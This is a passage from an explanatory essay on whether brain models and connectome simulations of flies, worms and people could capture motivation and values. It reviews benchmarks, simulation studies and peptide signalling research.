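They then tested whether they could identify the broader family a target belonged to. One family uses convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. The other uses attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. They scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 attention networks, leaving out the target's own design. The two families' scores overlapped for many layers. When the target was ResNet34, for instance, the families' centered kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly for seven layers.

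The results on real recordings were just as hard to interpret. Networks with very different designs got nearly the same scores on Brain-Score's data, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. AlexNet, one of the simpler networks, predicted the monkey brain at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so a better model of the brain would have little room to score higher.

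Better methods might help. Han and colleagues found that natural images and larger samples of units made the correct design easier to identify. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) restricts the mapping between model and brain to the kind that converts one animal's responses into another's. With that restriction, the researchers could still predict activity accurately, tell brain areas apart, and identify details such as how a neuron converts input into output. This suggests overly flexible mappings are part of the problem.

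But Han's six networks differed in their basic design. Two people with opposite values have brains of the same basic design, so a test of whether a copy of Ines shares her values would have to detect much smaller differences than the ones that sometimes didn't show up in these scores.

### The simulated zebrafish

A more lifelike test used a simulated animal. Young zebrafish turn and swim along with moving surroundings to avoid drifting, and researchers had already simulated the fish's body and the circuit behind this reflex. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) treated 36 units of that circuit as the brain to be modeled. They recorded the units' activity while the simulated fish saw four patterns of motion. They used three patterns for training and ordinary testing, and reserved the fourth to test predictions on a new kind of stimulus.

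The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the candidate models as short computer programs. In each of two searches, it wrote up to 500 programs, repeatedly revising earlier ones to reduce their prediction error on the three familiar patterns. In the second search, it also had information about the circuit's structure. Activity ran from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 means predictions were off by a tenth of the range on average.

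| | Without structural information | With structural information |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Best model, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Median of the top 50 models, familiar patterns | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Median of the top 50 models, new pattern | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |

The best model from the first search was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error was about 2,800 times as large on the new one. That error was also about 17 times the median among the top 50 models, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score meant choosing one that did worse than most on the new pattern. Structural information still reduced the median error on the new pattern by a factor of nearly 30.

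Lueckmann and colleagues could look inside the models and compare them with the real circuit. Eight units in the circuit receive visual signals, 24 combine those signals, and four send commands for swimming and turning. The best model from the first search predicted the 24 middle units mostly from their own past activity and made little use of their connections from the eight visual units. This worked as long as the motion stayed familiar. When the researchers switched every unit on and let the activity fade, this model oscillated, unlike the real circuit.

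The structural information divided the units into these three groups and specified which of the eight visual units connected to each of the 24 middle ones. It also specified that the middle units didn't depend on their own past, which ruled out the shortcut. It didn't include the strength of each connection or whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The best model inferred both from the activity, closely matching the real circuit. Its error in reproducing how the units influenced one another was 0.26, compared with 8.33 for the model without structural information.

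This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build models from connectomes, because it suggests that wiring and activity together can reveal what neither reveals alone. But the researchers could observe every unit without noise, and they gave their searches information that a map of synapses doesn't contain. Both searches used a signal showing when the fish was swimming and the fact that swimming changes the circuit's dynamics. The second also used information about which units swimming affects. A modeler couldn't learn from a connectome which neurons hunger affects in a mouse.

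The study also found that the right model can score badly. When the researchers tested the true circuit without giving it what the fish was seeing, its error was larger than that of a rule that assumed activity would stay the same. Without visual input the circuit's activity dies away, while in the fish the moving scene kept it going. Hunger could cause the same problem. If a benchmark mixes recordings from hungry and well-fed animals without labeling them, a model that responds correctly to hunger lacks the information it needs and may score worse than a model that always predicts the average.

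### Large models of real fish and mouse brains

ZAPBench, a benchmark Lueckmann helped develop, uses whole-brain recordings from a real larval zebrafish. Models have to forecast its neurons' future activity from their past activity. Based on the simulation, Lueckmann and colleagues recommend instead giving models the activity of the fish's sensory neurons and having them predict the activity of neurons downstream. They recommend testing the models mainly on new kinds of stimuli. Researchers are also preparing a connectome of the same fish, so they will soon be able to check whether real wiring helps as much as the simulated wiring did.

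Researchers have held a competition to predict the activity of large numbers of neurons in the mouse visual cortex from the videos the animals watched. In a harder test, cited by Feather and colleagues, researchers used such a model to design images that would make chosen neurons fire strongly, then showed the images to real animals. Success at this is better evidence than a correlation on held-out images, because the model has to be right about stimuli that nobody would otherwise have tried. It is still evidence about what the neurons respond to, and doesn't establish how the circuit produces the response or what the animal would do as a result.

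### Should a model be as close to a brain as another brain is?

Most benchmarks rank models against each other without specifying what would count as success. Feather and colleagues propose a pass mark called the NeuroAI Turing Test. Researchers choose a measure of difference and apply it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. The model passes if its differences from the animals are statistically indistinguishable from the animals' differences from each other and aren't systematically larger. To count as a model of the whole animal, it must pass on behavior as well as on brain activity.

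With five mice there are ten pairs of animals and only five comparisons with the model. With so few comparisons, even a large difference may go undetected, which makes the test easier to pass with less data. Noisy recordings also make it easier, because the animals look less alike. Feather and colleagues accept that a model can pass because the data are poor, and recommend adding neurons, images and repetitions until the similarity between animals stops rising.

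Even with perfect data, this is the wrong pass mark for a copy of one person. A model would pass if it resembled Ines's brain as closely as her neighbor's brain does, and her neighbor might have let her brother be evicted. The model should resemble Ines's brain as closely as her own brain does on another day. Feather and colleagues note that the similarity between brains is typically lower than the ceiling from repeated recordings of the same person, so this test would be harder to pass. They acknowledge that matching the individual may matter more for devices that connect to one person's brain, but consider a match to the group a necessary first step.

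They also explain how a model can resemble people's brains more closely than the brains resemble each other. The model may have learned something like an average brain. That would be a success for a general theory of vision but a bad sign in a copy of Ines, just as GPT-4.5's closeness to the average moral rating would be.

Höfling and colleagues add a stricter requirement, that a good model of V1 should resemble each of the other visual areas as much as V1 does. Each area has its own profile of similarities to the others, and these profiles are much the same from person to person. None of the 47 networks they tested matched the profiles as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly for most areas. With linear maps, they predicted V1 and later areas about equally well, which makes them useful for prediction but poor models of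 V1 in particular.

### What the recordings leave out

A model can only get credit for matching the parts of the brain that researchers recorded.

| Benchmark or study | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Brain-Score in 2020 (Schrimpf and colleagues) | V1, V2, V4 and IT, and object recognition |
| Eight datasets used in 2026 (Gokce and colleagues) | Responses to still images in macaques and humans |
| Video scans (Höfling and colleagues) | Human visual areas |
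| ZAPBench (Lueckmann and colleagues) | The whole brain of a larval zebrafish |

Brain-Score has since grown to include dozens of datasets and a new section on human language, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. Feather and colleagues also discuss results from outside these areas. In the rodent entorhinal cortex, which is involved in navigation, models are almost as similar to an animal's brain activity as another animal's activity is. They fall far short of the similarity between animals in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, and short of the similarity between people in hearing and language. None of the benchmarks in the table concentrates on areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, where neurons respond to how much an animal values what is on offer.

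A perfect score in visual areas would still be some evidence. A copy of Ines that couldn't recognize her brother's face, or see that he was upset, couldn't respond to his trouble as she does. But the hungry mouse and the homesick mouse could see the pantry exactly the same way and want different things from it, so a perfect model of one mouse's visual cortex might also be a perfect model of the other's. Mineault and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review. They list models of sensory systems as a way to help AI cope with unexpected inputs, and put inferring the brain's reward functions under the separate problem of specifying what an AI system should do.

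A copy could match a person's activity in language areas without sharing her values, even though people can put their values into words. Suppose the copy's activity in these areas matched Ines's perfectly while each read that her brother was facing eviction. The copy would probably have understood the sentence as she did, but so would a landlord who was glad to see him go. If Ines's worry affected her language areas, a perfect match would have to include that effect, but the copy could still lack the distress that makes her pay her brother's rent.

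Recording the whole brain, as ZAPBench does, includes the relevant neurons, but a single average can hide large errors on them. Suppose a model has an error of 0.01 on 9,900 neurons and 0.10 on the 100 neurons that change most with hunger. Its average error is 0.0109, barely above the 0.01 it would have if it predicted those 100 as well as the rest. Researchers would need to know which neurons those are and report their score separately.

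Averaging over repeated showings of an image causes a similar problem. Höfling and colleagues averaged each person's responses to a video over several showings, a sensible way to reduce noise when studying vision. But suppose one of Ines's neurons responds to a picture of bread with 12 spikes per second when she is hungry and 4 when she has just eaten. If she sees the picture equally often in each state, the average is 8, and a model that always predicts 8 gets a perfect score. The noise ceiling makes this worse, because it counts the difference between her hungry and fed responses as noise that no model could predict. To test whether a copy's response to bread depends on hunger as hers does, researchers would have to record her in both states and score the copy separately in each.

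## What do the worm and fly simulations show?

Researchers have turned the wiring maps of two animals, the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, into running models. A fly accepts some foods, rejects others, and goes looking for the ones it likes, though it doesn't have values in the way Ines does. If copying a brain's wiring can carry even a simple preference into a model, that preference should show up in these simulations. But all of them contain parts that didn't come from the map, and in the most lifelike ones those parts produce much of the behavior.

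### Filling the gaps in the map

To map a fly's brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Mineault estimates that proofreading the first complete fly brain took 33 person-years. The finished map does not include the strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each neuron.

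Some modelers fill these gaps by applying one set of laboratory-measured values to every neuron. Others train the missing values until the network can do a job that the real circuit does. Many also train a separate network to turn the model's activity into movement, because they don't know exactly how the neurons drive the muscles. Success is weaker evidence about the wiring when more of the system has been trained.

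### Sugar in, proboscis out

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, trained almost nothing. They modeled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain and gave them all the same electrical properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with a voltage $v$ and an input $g$, which jumps when a connected neuron fires and then fades:

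$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}.$$

Here $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. The neuron fires when $v$ rises 7 millivolts above rest. Each spike changes $g$ by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. A spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses therefore adds 27.5 millivolts to $g$, but $g$ fades so quickly that $v$ rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. It takes two such spikes arriving together to make a resting neuron fire.

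The researchers tuned only one number, the 0.275. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the tube a fly eats with. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100. The comparison favored the real wiring, because the researchers had chosen 0.275 so that sugar would make MN9 fire strongly.

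The predictions that Shiu and colleagues checked in live flies are better evidence, because the model hadn't been tuned to produce them. For example, earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding. They could cancel the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could cancel both. The researchers engineered flies whose Ir94e or bitter-sensing neurons could be switched on with light, and offered them weak and strong sugar water. The flies behaved as the model had predicted.

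The model also correctly predicted details that someone reading the map might have missed. When dust touches a fly's antennae, sensory neurons there trigger grooming, partly through a neuron called aBN1. Two groups of these sensory neurons connect directly to aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that the first group would activate aBN1 strongly and the second wouldn't, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. In the model, inhibitory neurons between the second group and aBN1 cancel the direct signal.

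91 percent of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test were correct. Most of the 164 came from a screen of 106 neuron types, in which they activated one type at a time in live flies and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. A rule that always predicted no movement would have been right about 92, or 87 percent, because only 14 types lift the proboscis. More impressively, the model identified 10 of those 14 and wrongly included one other type. Excluding the screen, 84 percent of its predictions were correct.

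Some of the model's errors have known causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. The model therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed one called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

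Other results depend on assumptions that the wiring map can't confirm. About a quarter of fly neurons use glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit other neurons. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Two models built from the same wiring map could therefore respond differently to bitter food.

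### Opposite answers from the same wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues trained the missing parameters instead. Their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type had the same properties, which left only 734 parameters to find. The researchers showed the network video clips and adjusted these parameters until it could estimate how things in the scene were moving. They didn't train it on recordings of neural activity, so they could test it against the results of 26 earlier studies.

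The researchers trained 50 versions of the fly model with the same wiring and focused on the ten that did the task best. Earlier experiments had established whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light appearing or to light disappearing. The median prediction of the ten versions was correct for all 32 types, and the best single version was correct for 30. Guessing would have got about 16 right. The versions also correctly identified the well-known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and the directions they prefer.

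To find out what produced these successes, the researchers tested the network with some of this information removed. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted the responses to light and dark well, but it predicted poorly which neurons detect motion in which direction. When they trained the network but gave it only the connections between types of neuron, not between individual cells, its predictions were poor. Predicting the responses to light and dark therefore depended mainly on the wiring, including which connections excite and which inhibit, while predicting the direction of motion also required training on the task.

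Even the full wiring and the training together didn't always determine how a neuron would respond. In some of the 50 versions, a neuron called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group to neither. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than half a percent. Like the hungry mouse and the homesick mouse, these versions do nearly the same thing for different internal reasons. A measurement inside the brain helped tell them apart. When the researchers kept only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the neurons that feed into it also had the correct responses.

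This approach may be harder to apply to densely connected circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues tested it on artificial networks whose true activity they knew. When they used only which neurons connect, the reconstructed activity correlated with the true activity at 0.85 in networks with a tenth of the possible connections and at 0.38 in networks with four-fifths of them. When they also used estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9.

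### Adding a body

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects a simulated worm nervous system to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The body's movements change what the worm senses, which in turn affects its next movement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modelers combined the connectome with data on the neurons' shapes, ion channels and activity. Since they used the activity recordings to build the model, a match with those recordings isn't an independent test.

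So far, the simulated worm only crawls in a zigzag. When the modelers removed synapses or gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, activity throughout the network changed and the worm moved forward less well. This shows that the model depends on its connections, but not that they have to match a real worm's. A network with invented wiring that had been tuned to crawl would probably also crawl less well if connections were removed. A better test would be to shuffle the wiring, tune the model again and see whether it still crawls.

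In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now leads engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks toward some banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. An announcement reprinted by Human Progress attributed this behavior to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and said that Shiu's earlier model had predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. That figure matches the screen of 106 neuron types, which tested only whether the proboscis lifted.

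Eon Systems' published technical account is more modest. It describes a program that combines Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body is touching or tasting into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly. Two neurons control steering, another controls forward speed and MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain toward the body.

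The leg movements come from controllers that researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The company compares this to using a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake to predict where it will go, without simulating the engine. It also calls the visual input "decorative", because it currently has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

The wiring determines which output neurons fire when the fly tastes sugar or gets dusty. But Shiu's model could already simulate that without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the wiring. The company's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. How sharply the fly turns toward the banana depends on those choices, so a sharper turn doesn't show that the fly wants the banana more.

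Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, 2026) that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly". In its own account, Eon also warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

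### Flies that play video games

On September 3, 2026, the research center HHMI Janelia, Google and other collaborators released the male fly connectome used for the game videos, a map of the animal's whole central nervous system. Google Research calls it the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). It includes more than 166,000 neurons and covers the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modelers can now follow connections from the senses through the brain to the neurons that control the muscles. The earlier brain map included only part of that path.

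Within days, a graduate student had put a virtual fly into Minecraft, as Huxiu reported in *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). A software engineer at Coinbase announced that the fly brain was learning to play Doom, according to Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). Others had it play Beat Saber, in which the player slices blocks in time to music.

Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could check don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others. The model hardly used what the simulated fly saw, so it had probably learned a sequence of movements that suited that song. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other demonstrations, whose creators trained a flexible network on top of the connectome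 or changed its connections during training.

boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's attempt to close the loop. The project simulates the male fly's nervous system with Shiu's settings, takes visual input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine send data on its movements back to the neurons for balance and leg position. The page says two earlier game projects lack this step. The loop is complete, but the machine isn't a fly's body, so the builder had to decide how each signal should map onto it.

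*I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn* reports that the connectome didn't learn to play the game. In a comment on it, Downes (2026) suggests that fly brains may be incapable of learning Pong. If so, a faithful model should fail at it too, and a virtual fly that plays Doom well should make people more suspicious of the simulation.

### The worm that walked like a fly

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded to this kind of claim by building a deliberately wrong model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They set the strength of each connection among the worm's 302 neurons from its number of synapses and did not train the network. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and trunk. The researchers mixed the sensors' signals at random and fed them into the worm's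 82 sensory neurons, including ones that normally detect chemicals or touch.

Then they trained a separate network, the decoder, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The decoder learned by trial and error, rewarded for matching the movements of real walking flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more neurons to control its legs than a worm has in total.

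Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. They argue that the worm's wiring only supplied varied, changing signals, which the decoder could combine into whatever movements it needed. Engineers call this reservoir computing and often use a randomly connected network to supply the signals. The same problem arises when a flexible map predicts a neuron's activity from an artificial network that works quite differently from the brain.

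The paper's reviewers at the journal eLife agreed with its warning but found gaps in the argument. Brunton and colleagues had said that a random network would work equally well, but they hadn't tried one. One reviewer asked them to shuffle the worm's connections, or replace the worm with a random network or another simple system, and see whether the fly still walked. Without that test, they couldn't rule out that the worm's wiring contributed to the walking.

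Two reviewers suggested what that could be. Walking is rhythmic, and so is a worm's wriggling, so the decoder might have used rhythms that the worm's circuits are good at producing. Suppose the activity of one neuron follows $\sin \omega t$ and that of another follows $\cos \omega t$. For any weights $a$ and $b$,

$$a \sin \omega t + b \cos \omega t = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}\,\sin(\omega t + \varphi),$$

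where $\varphi$ depends on $a$ and $b$. A decoder could therefore give each joint a regular swing of any size and timing using only two neurons and two weights. The rhythm didn't have to come from the worm, however. According to the paper, the neurons' activity was cyclic because signals from the stepping legs were driving it. Either way, walking may be an unusually easy case. One reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight.

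The most difficult objection was that Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was nonsense. The paper doesn't explain how they could have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly. Another reviewer wondered whether a meaningful solution would use fewer neurons, but nobody has shown that it would.

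Shiu's experiments suggest a more direct check. A modeler can switch a neuron on or off in the model to predict the effect, then test the prediction by doing the same to the matching neuron in a live fly. The sphinx would fail this check because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

The sphinx shows that a body can walk realistically without the right brain, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a model has the right brain. The right wiring could still help in some cases.

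### Does the right wiring help?

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison the sphinx's reviewers wanted. Its model, FlyGM, also uses a trained network to turn neural activity into movement, but the wiring in the middle comes from a fly. The researchers kept those connections fixed and trained the parts that bring in sensory information and send out commands, the rule by which neurons update their activity, and a set of properties for each neuron.

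They then replaced the fly's wiring with other networks and repeated the training. One control shuffled the connections but kept the number of incoming and outgoing connections for each neuron. Another connected the neurons completely at random. A third was an ordinary artificial network not based on a connectome. The table gives the average error in the virtual fly's orientation, in degrees.

| Network | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
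|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, with all connections equal | 5.90 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled fly wiring, with all connections equal | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary artificial network | 7.18 | 13.90 |
| Random wiring, with all connections equal | 11.33 | 125.36 |

FlyGM made the smallest errors and learned faster than the controls. But the shuffled network and the ordinary one still produced walking and turning, which supports the sphinx's main lesson. Comparing the first and third rows exaggerates the value of connecting the right neurons, because the shuffled network lacked synapse counts and signs. When all connections were equal in both networks, the real wiring reduced the error in sharp turns by 2.55 degrees instead of 5.26.

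Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. At least one of these models therefore has the wrong sign for many of its connections, yet each did well on its own tests. In Shiu's model, the sign given to glutamate determined whether the fly rejected bitter food. FlyGM could have the wrong sign for a quarter of its neurons and still walk better than the controls, because its designers trained everything around the wiring to make it walk.

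Sensory, central and motor neurons also developed distinct patterns of activity in FlyGM but not in the completely random network. The FlyGM paper attributes this to the fly's specific wiring. But it doesn't report the same analysis for the shuffled network, so the patterns might depend only on how many connections each neuron has.

The models therefore provide very different amounts of evidence about the wiring.

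| Model | What the wiring explains | What modelers trained or chose | Test with altered wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and grooming (Shiu and colleagues) | Which neurons respond, and what they trigger | One constant, and the sign of each transmitter | Shuffling stopped the feeding response in 99 of 100 runs |
| Motion vision (Lappalainen and colleagues) | Preferences for light or dark, and part of motion detection | 734 properties of neurons and synapses | Less detailed wiring gave poor predictions |
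| BAAIWorm (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Unclear | A model that combines many kinds of data | Removing connections impaired crawling |
| Virtual fly (Eon Systems) | Which output neurons respond to taste and dust | Links to the senses and body, and the walking itself | None described |
| FlyGM (Jin and colleagues) | Faster learning and smaller errors | Nearly everything except the connections | Shuffled wiring walked less accurately |

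The strongest evidence comes from the models that look least like an animal. Shiu's fly model has no body and doesn't move, but it correctly predicted what particular neurons would do in live flies. Eon's simulated fly looks far more alive, but mostly because of trained controllers.

### What does an embodied Turing test add?

In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave as capably as a real one in a physical or simulated world. It would suit animals that can't answer questionnaires. It is also harder to pass than a test that scores one prediction at a time, because each of the model's actions affects the situation it faces next. A small error can tip the body over and leave the model in a position it was never trained on. Jin and colleagues tried a network of spiking neurons, which resemble real neurons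 more closely than the units in their ordinary network, and it never learned a stable walk. Centaur could avoid this kind of difficulty as long as testers kept giving it the human participant's latest actions.

But an imitator can also pass an embodied test. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly whose controller is an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. It has no connectome, yet it walks, follows complicated flight paths and steers by sight. It imitates flies as Park's interview agents imitate people. Jin and colleagues first trained FlyGM, their connectome-based model, to imitate controllers developed for this virtual fly.

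Watching what a virtual fly does when two things it might want conflict is therefore a much more useful test of its values than watching it walk well. A tester could put sugar on one side of the arena and water on the other, or make the fly cross something bitter to reach food. The tester would need to give the same choices to the imitator and to a model with shuffled wiring, because if all three chose as a real fly does, the choices wouldn't be evidence that the wiring had preserved the fly's preferences.

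### Does any of these simulations want anything?

Shiu's model contains something like a preference. Sugar triggers feeding, bitter tastes prevent it, and Ir94e neurons prevent it only when the sugar is weak. The researchers tuned the model only to respond to sugar, so how it weighs tastes against each other came mostly from the wiring and from assumptions about which neurons excite and which inhibit. The model matched the behavior of live flies on combinations that nobody had used to build it. Ines's copy failed this kind of test when her brother lost his job. For one small decision, a connectome-based model has therefore reproduced flies' choices in situations it wasn't built from, which is the second meaning of "the same values".

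The fly model doesn't reproduce the motivation behind feeding. A live fly extends its proboscis to sugar when it is hungry, but the model responds whenever someone activates its sugar neurons, no matter how often they have been activated before. It also can't go looking for food, because its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them. Shiu and colleagues treat neurons that release dopamine as ordinary excitatory neurons, and Jin and colleagues leave dopamine off their lists of excitatory and inhibitory transmitters.

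In its walking task, FlyGM follows a path it is given rather than choosing its own destination. Of the 1,253 numbers it receives at each step, 455 describe that path and the direction it should face, and training rewarded it for following the path. A real fly might take the same route because it smelled fruit, but nothing in FlyGM corresponds to the fruit or to the fly's interest in it.

The success with taste may also be harder to repeat in people. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to another and drives much of what flies do, whereas learning shapes much of the function of the mammalian cortex. So a map of one fly's brain can show what flies in general do with sugar. Ines's concern for her brother probably depends much more on how learning has changed her synapses, and Shiu's method gives every synapse the same strength.

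## What has to be copied for motivation to survive?

A fly that has just eaten and one that has gone half a day without food can have the same wiring, but the hungry fly is more likely to extend its proboscis for sugar water. The fly simulations respond to sugar the same way whether or not the fly they represent has eaten. Cases where motivation changes but the wiring doesn't are the best guide to what a copy needs besides a wiring map.

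### One worm circuit, two ways of looking for food

The worm *C. elegans* alternates between two states while on a lawn of the bacteria it eats. When roaming, it moves forward fast and occasionally changes direction. When dwelling, it creeps back and forth over a small area. Each state can last for tens of minutes, but the worm switches between them too abruptly to have rewired itself. Worms dwell more where food is plentiful and after starvation, and roam more where food is poor.

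Flavell, Pokala and colleagues found that serotonin starts and prolongs dwelling in the worm, while PDF, a neuropeptide (a short chain of amino acids), does the same for roaming (*Serotonin and the neuropeptide PDF initiate and extend opposing behavioral states*).

In *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021) recorded ten neurons in freely crawling worms. Nine of the ten changed their activity when the worm switched between roaming and dwelling. NSM, a neuron that releases serotonin, became more active an average of about 23 seconds before dwelling began. When the researchers activated NSM with light, several neurons that are active during roaming went quiet and the worm slowed down. NSM and the neurons that respond to serotonin and PDF inhibit each other, so whichever side is more active tends to stay that way until something,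 such as a food odor, shifts the balance.

All of these neurons are in the worm's connectome, but they have so many connections to each other and to other neurons that nobody could work out from the map which connections controlled the two states. A modeler with only the map also couldn't know that serotonin from NSM can hold the worm in one place for minutes at a time.

The same peptide can contribute to quite different motivations. *PDF-1 neuropeptide signaling modulates a neural circuit for mate-searching behavior* (2012) reports that PDF also makes male worms search for a mate, acting through neurons that both sexes have.

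### Signals that bypass the wires

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the worm's wiring predicts where signals go. In 113 worms, the researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the other neurons in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310. Their statistical standard was strict, so many of the remaining pairs are undecided.

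They then activated the same neurons in a simulation built from the connectome. Real worms tended to show larger responses where the simulation predicted large ones. Overall, though, its predictions fitted the measurements worse than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons. Choosing the best possible strength and sign for each wired connection improved the fit, but it was still poor. The unknown strengths of the worm's synapses are therefore unlikely to be the whole problem.

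Some of the missing signals don't travel through synapses. A neuron can release peptides into the surrounding fluid, and they drift to any neuron with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated their measurements in mutant worms that are bad at releasing these peptides, and the signals in these worms matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections. In ordinary worms, activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron where the simulation had predicted none. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.

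The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, at about the same speed as other pairs. A peptide can even reverse the effect a modeler would expect from other evidence. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

These results have limitations. The researchers had to hold the worms still, and the engineered strain crawls at about a seventh of the normal speed even when free. Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. But many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on the simulation. Drifting peptides may matter less in larger brains, where they have farther to travel.

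*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft map of these wireless links. Laboratory tests had established which peptides activate which receptors, and gene-expression data showed which neurons make each peptide and receptor. The researchers linked two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other makes its receptor, and both run through the same bundle of nerve fibers.

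The resulting peptide network has roughly 31,000 links, or about 34 percent of all those possible between the worm's 302 neurons. The synaptic connectome has about 2,300, or 2.5 percent. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons are linked in both, so about 95 percent of the peptide links join neurons with no synapse between them, and about two-thirds of the synaptic connections join neurons that could also signal by peptide.

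The pharynx, the muscular tube the worm eats with, may be the most interesting part of the map for motivation. Its neurons form a nearly separate network in the wiring diagram. But in a version of the peptide map that includes slightly longer-range signals, every type of pharyngeal neuron gets at least 90 percent of its incoming links from outside the pharynx. If the rest of the nervous system affects how the worm eats, it probably does so largely through peptides.

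However, the map shows only which signals are possible, not when a neuron releases a peptide, how much it releases, or how the receiving neuron responds.

### Hunger and courtship in the fly

Researchers have traced some effects of hunger to particular neurons in the fly. Inagaki, in *Visualizing neuromodulation in vivo*, found that hunger causes the release of dopamine onto the sugar-sensing neurons, which then respond more strongly to sugar. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022), in *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, looked deeper in the brain by using light to switch on neurons at each stage of the feeding circuit, from the sugar sensors to the motor neuron MN9, in both fed and hungry flies. Hungry flies should extend their proboscis more often than fed flies if hunger acts at the activated stage or a later one, but not if it acts only at earlier stages.

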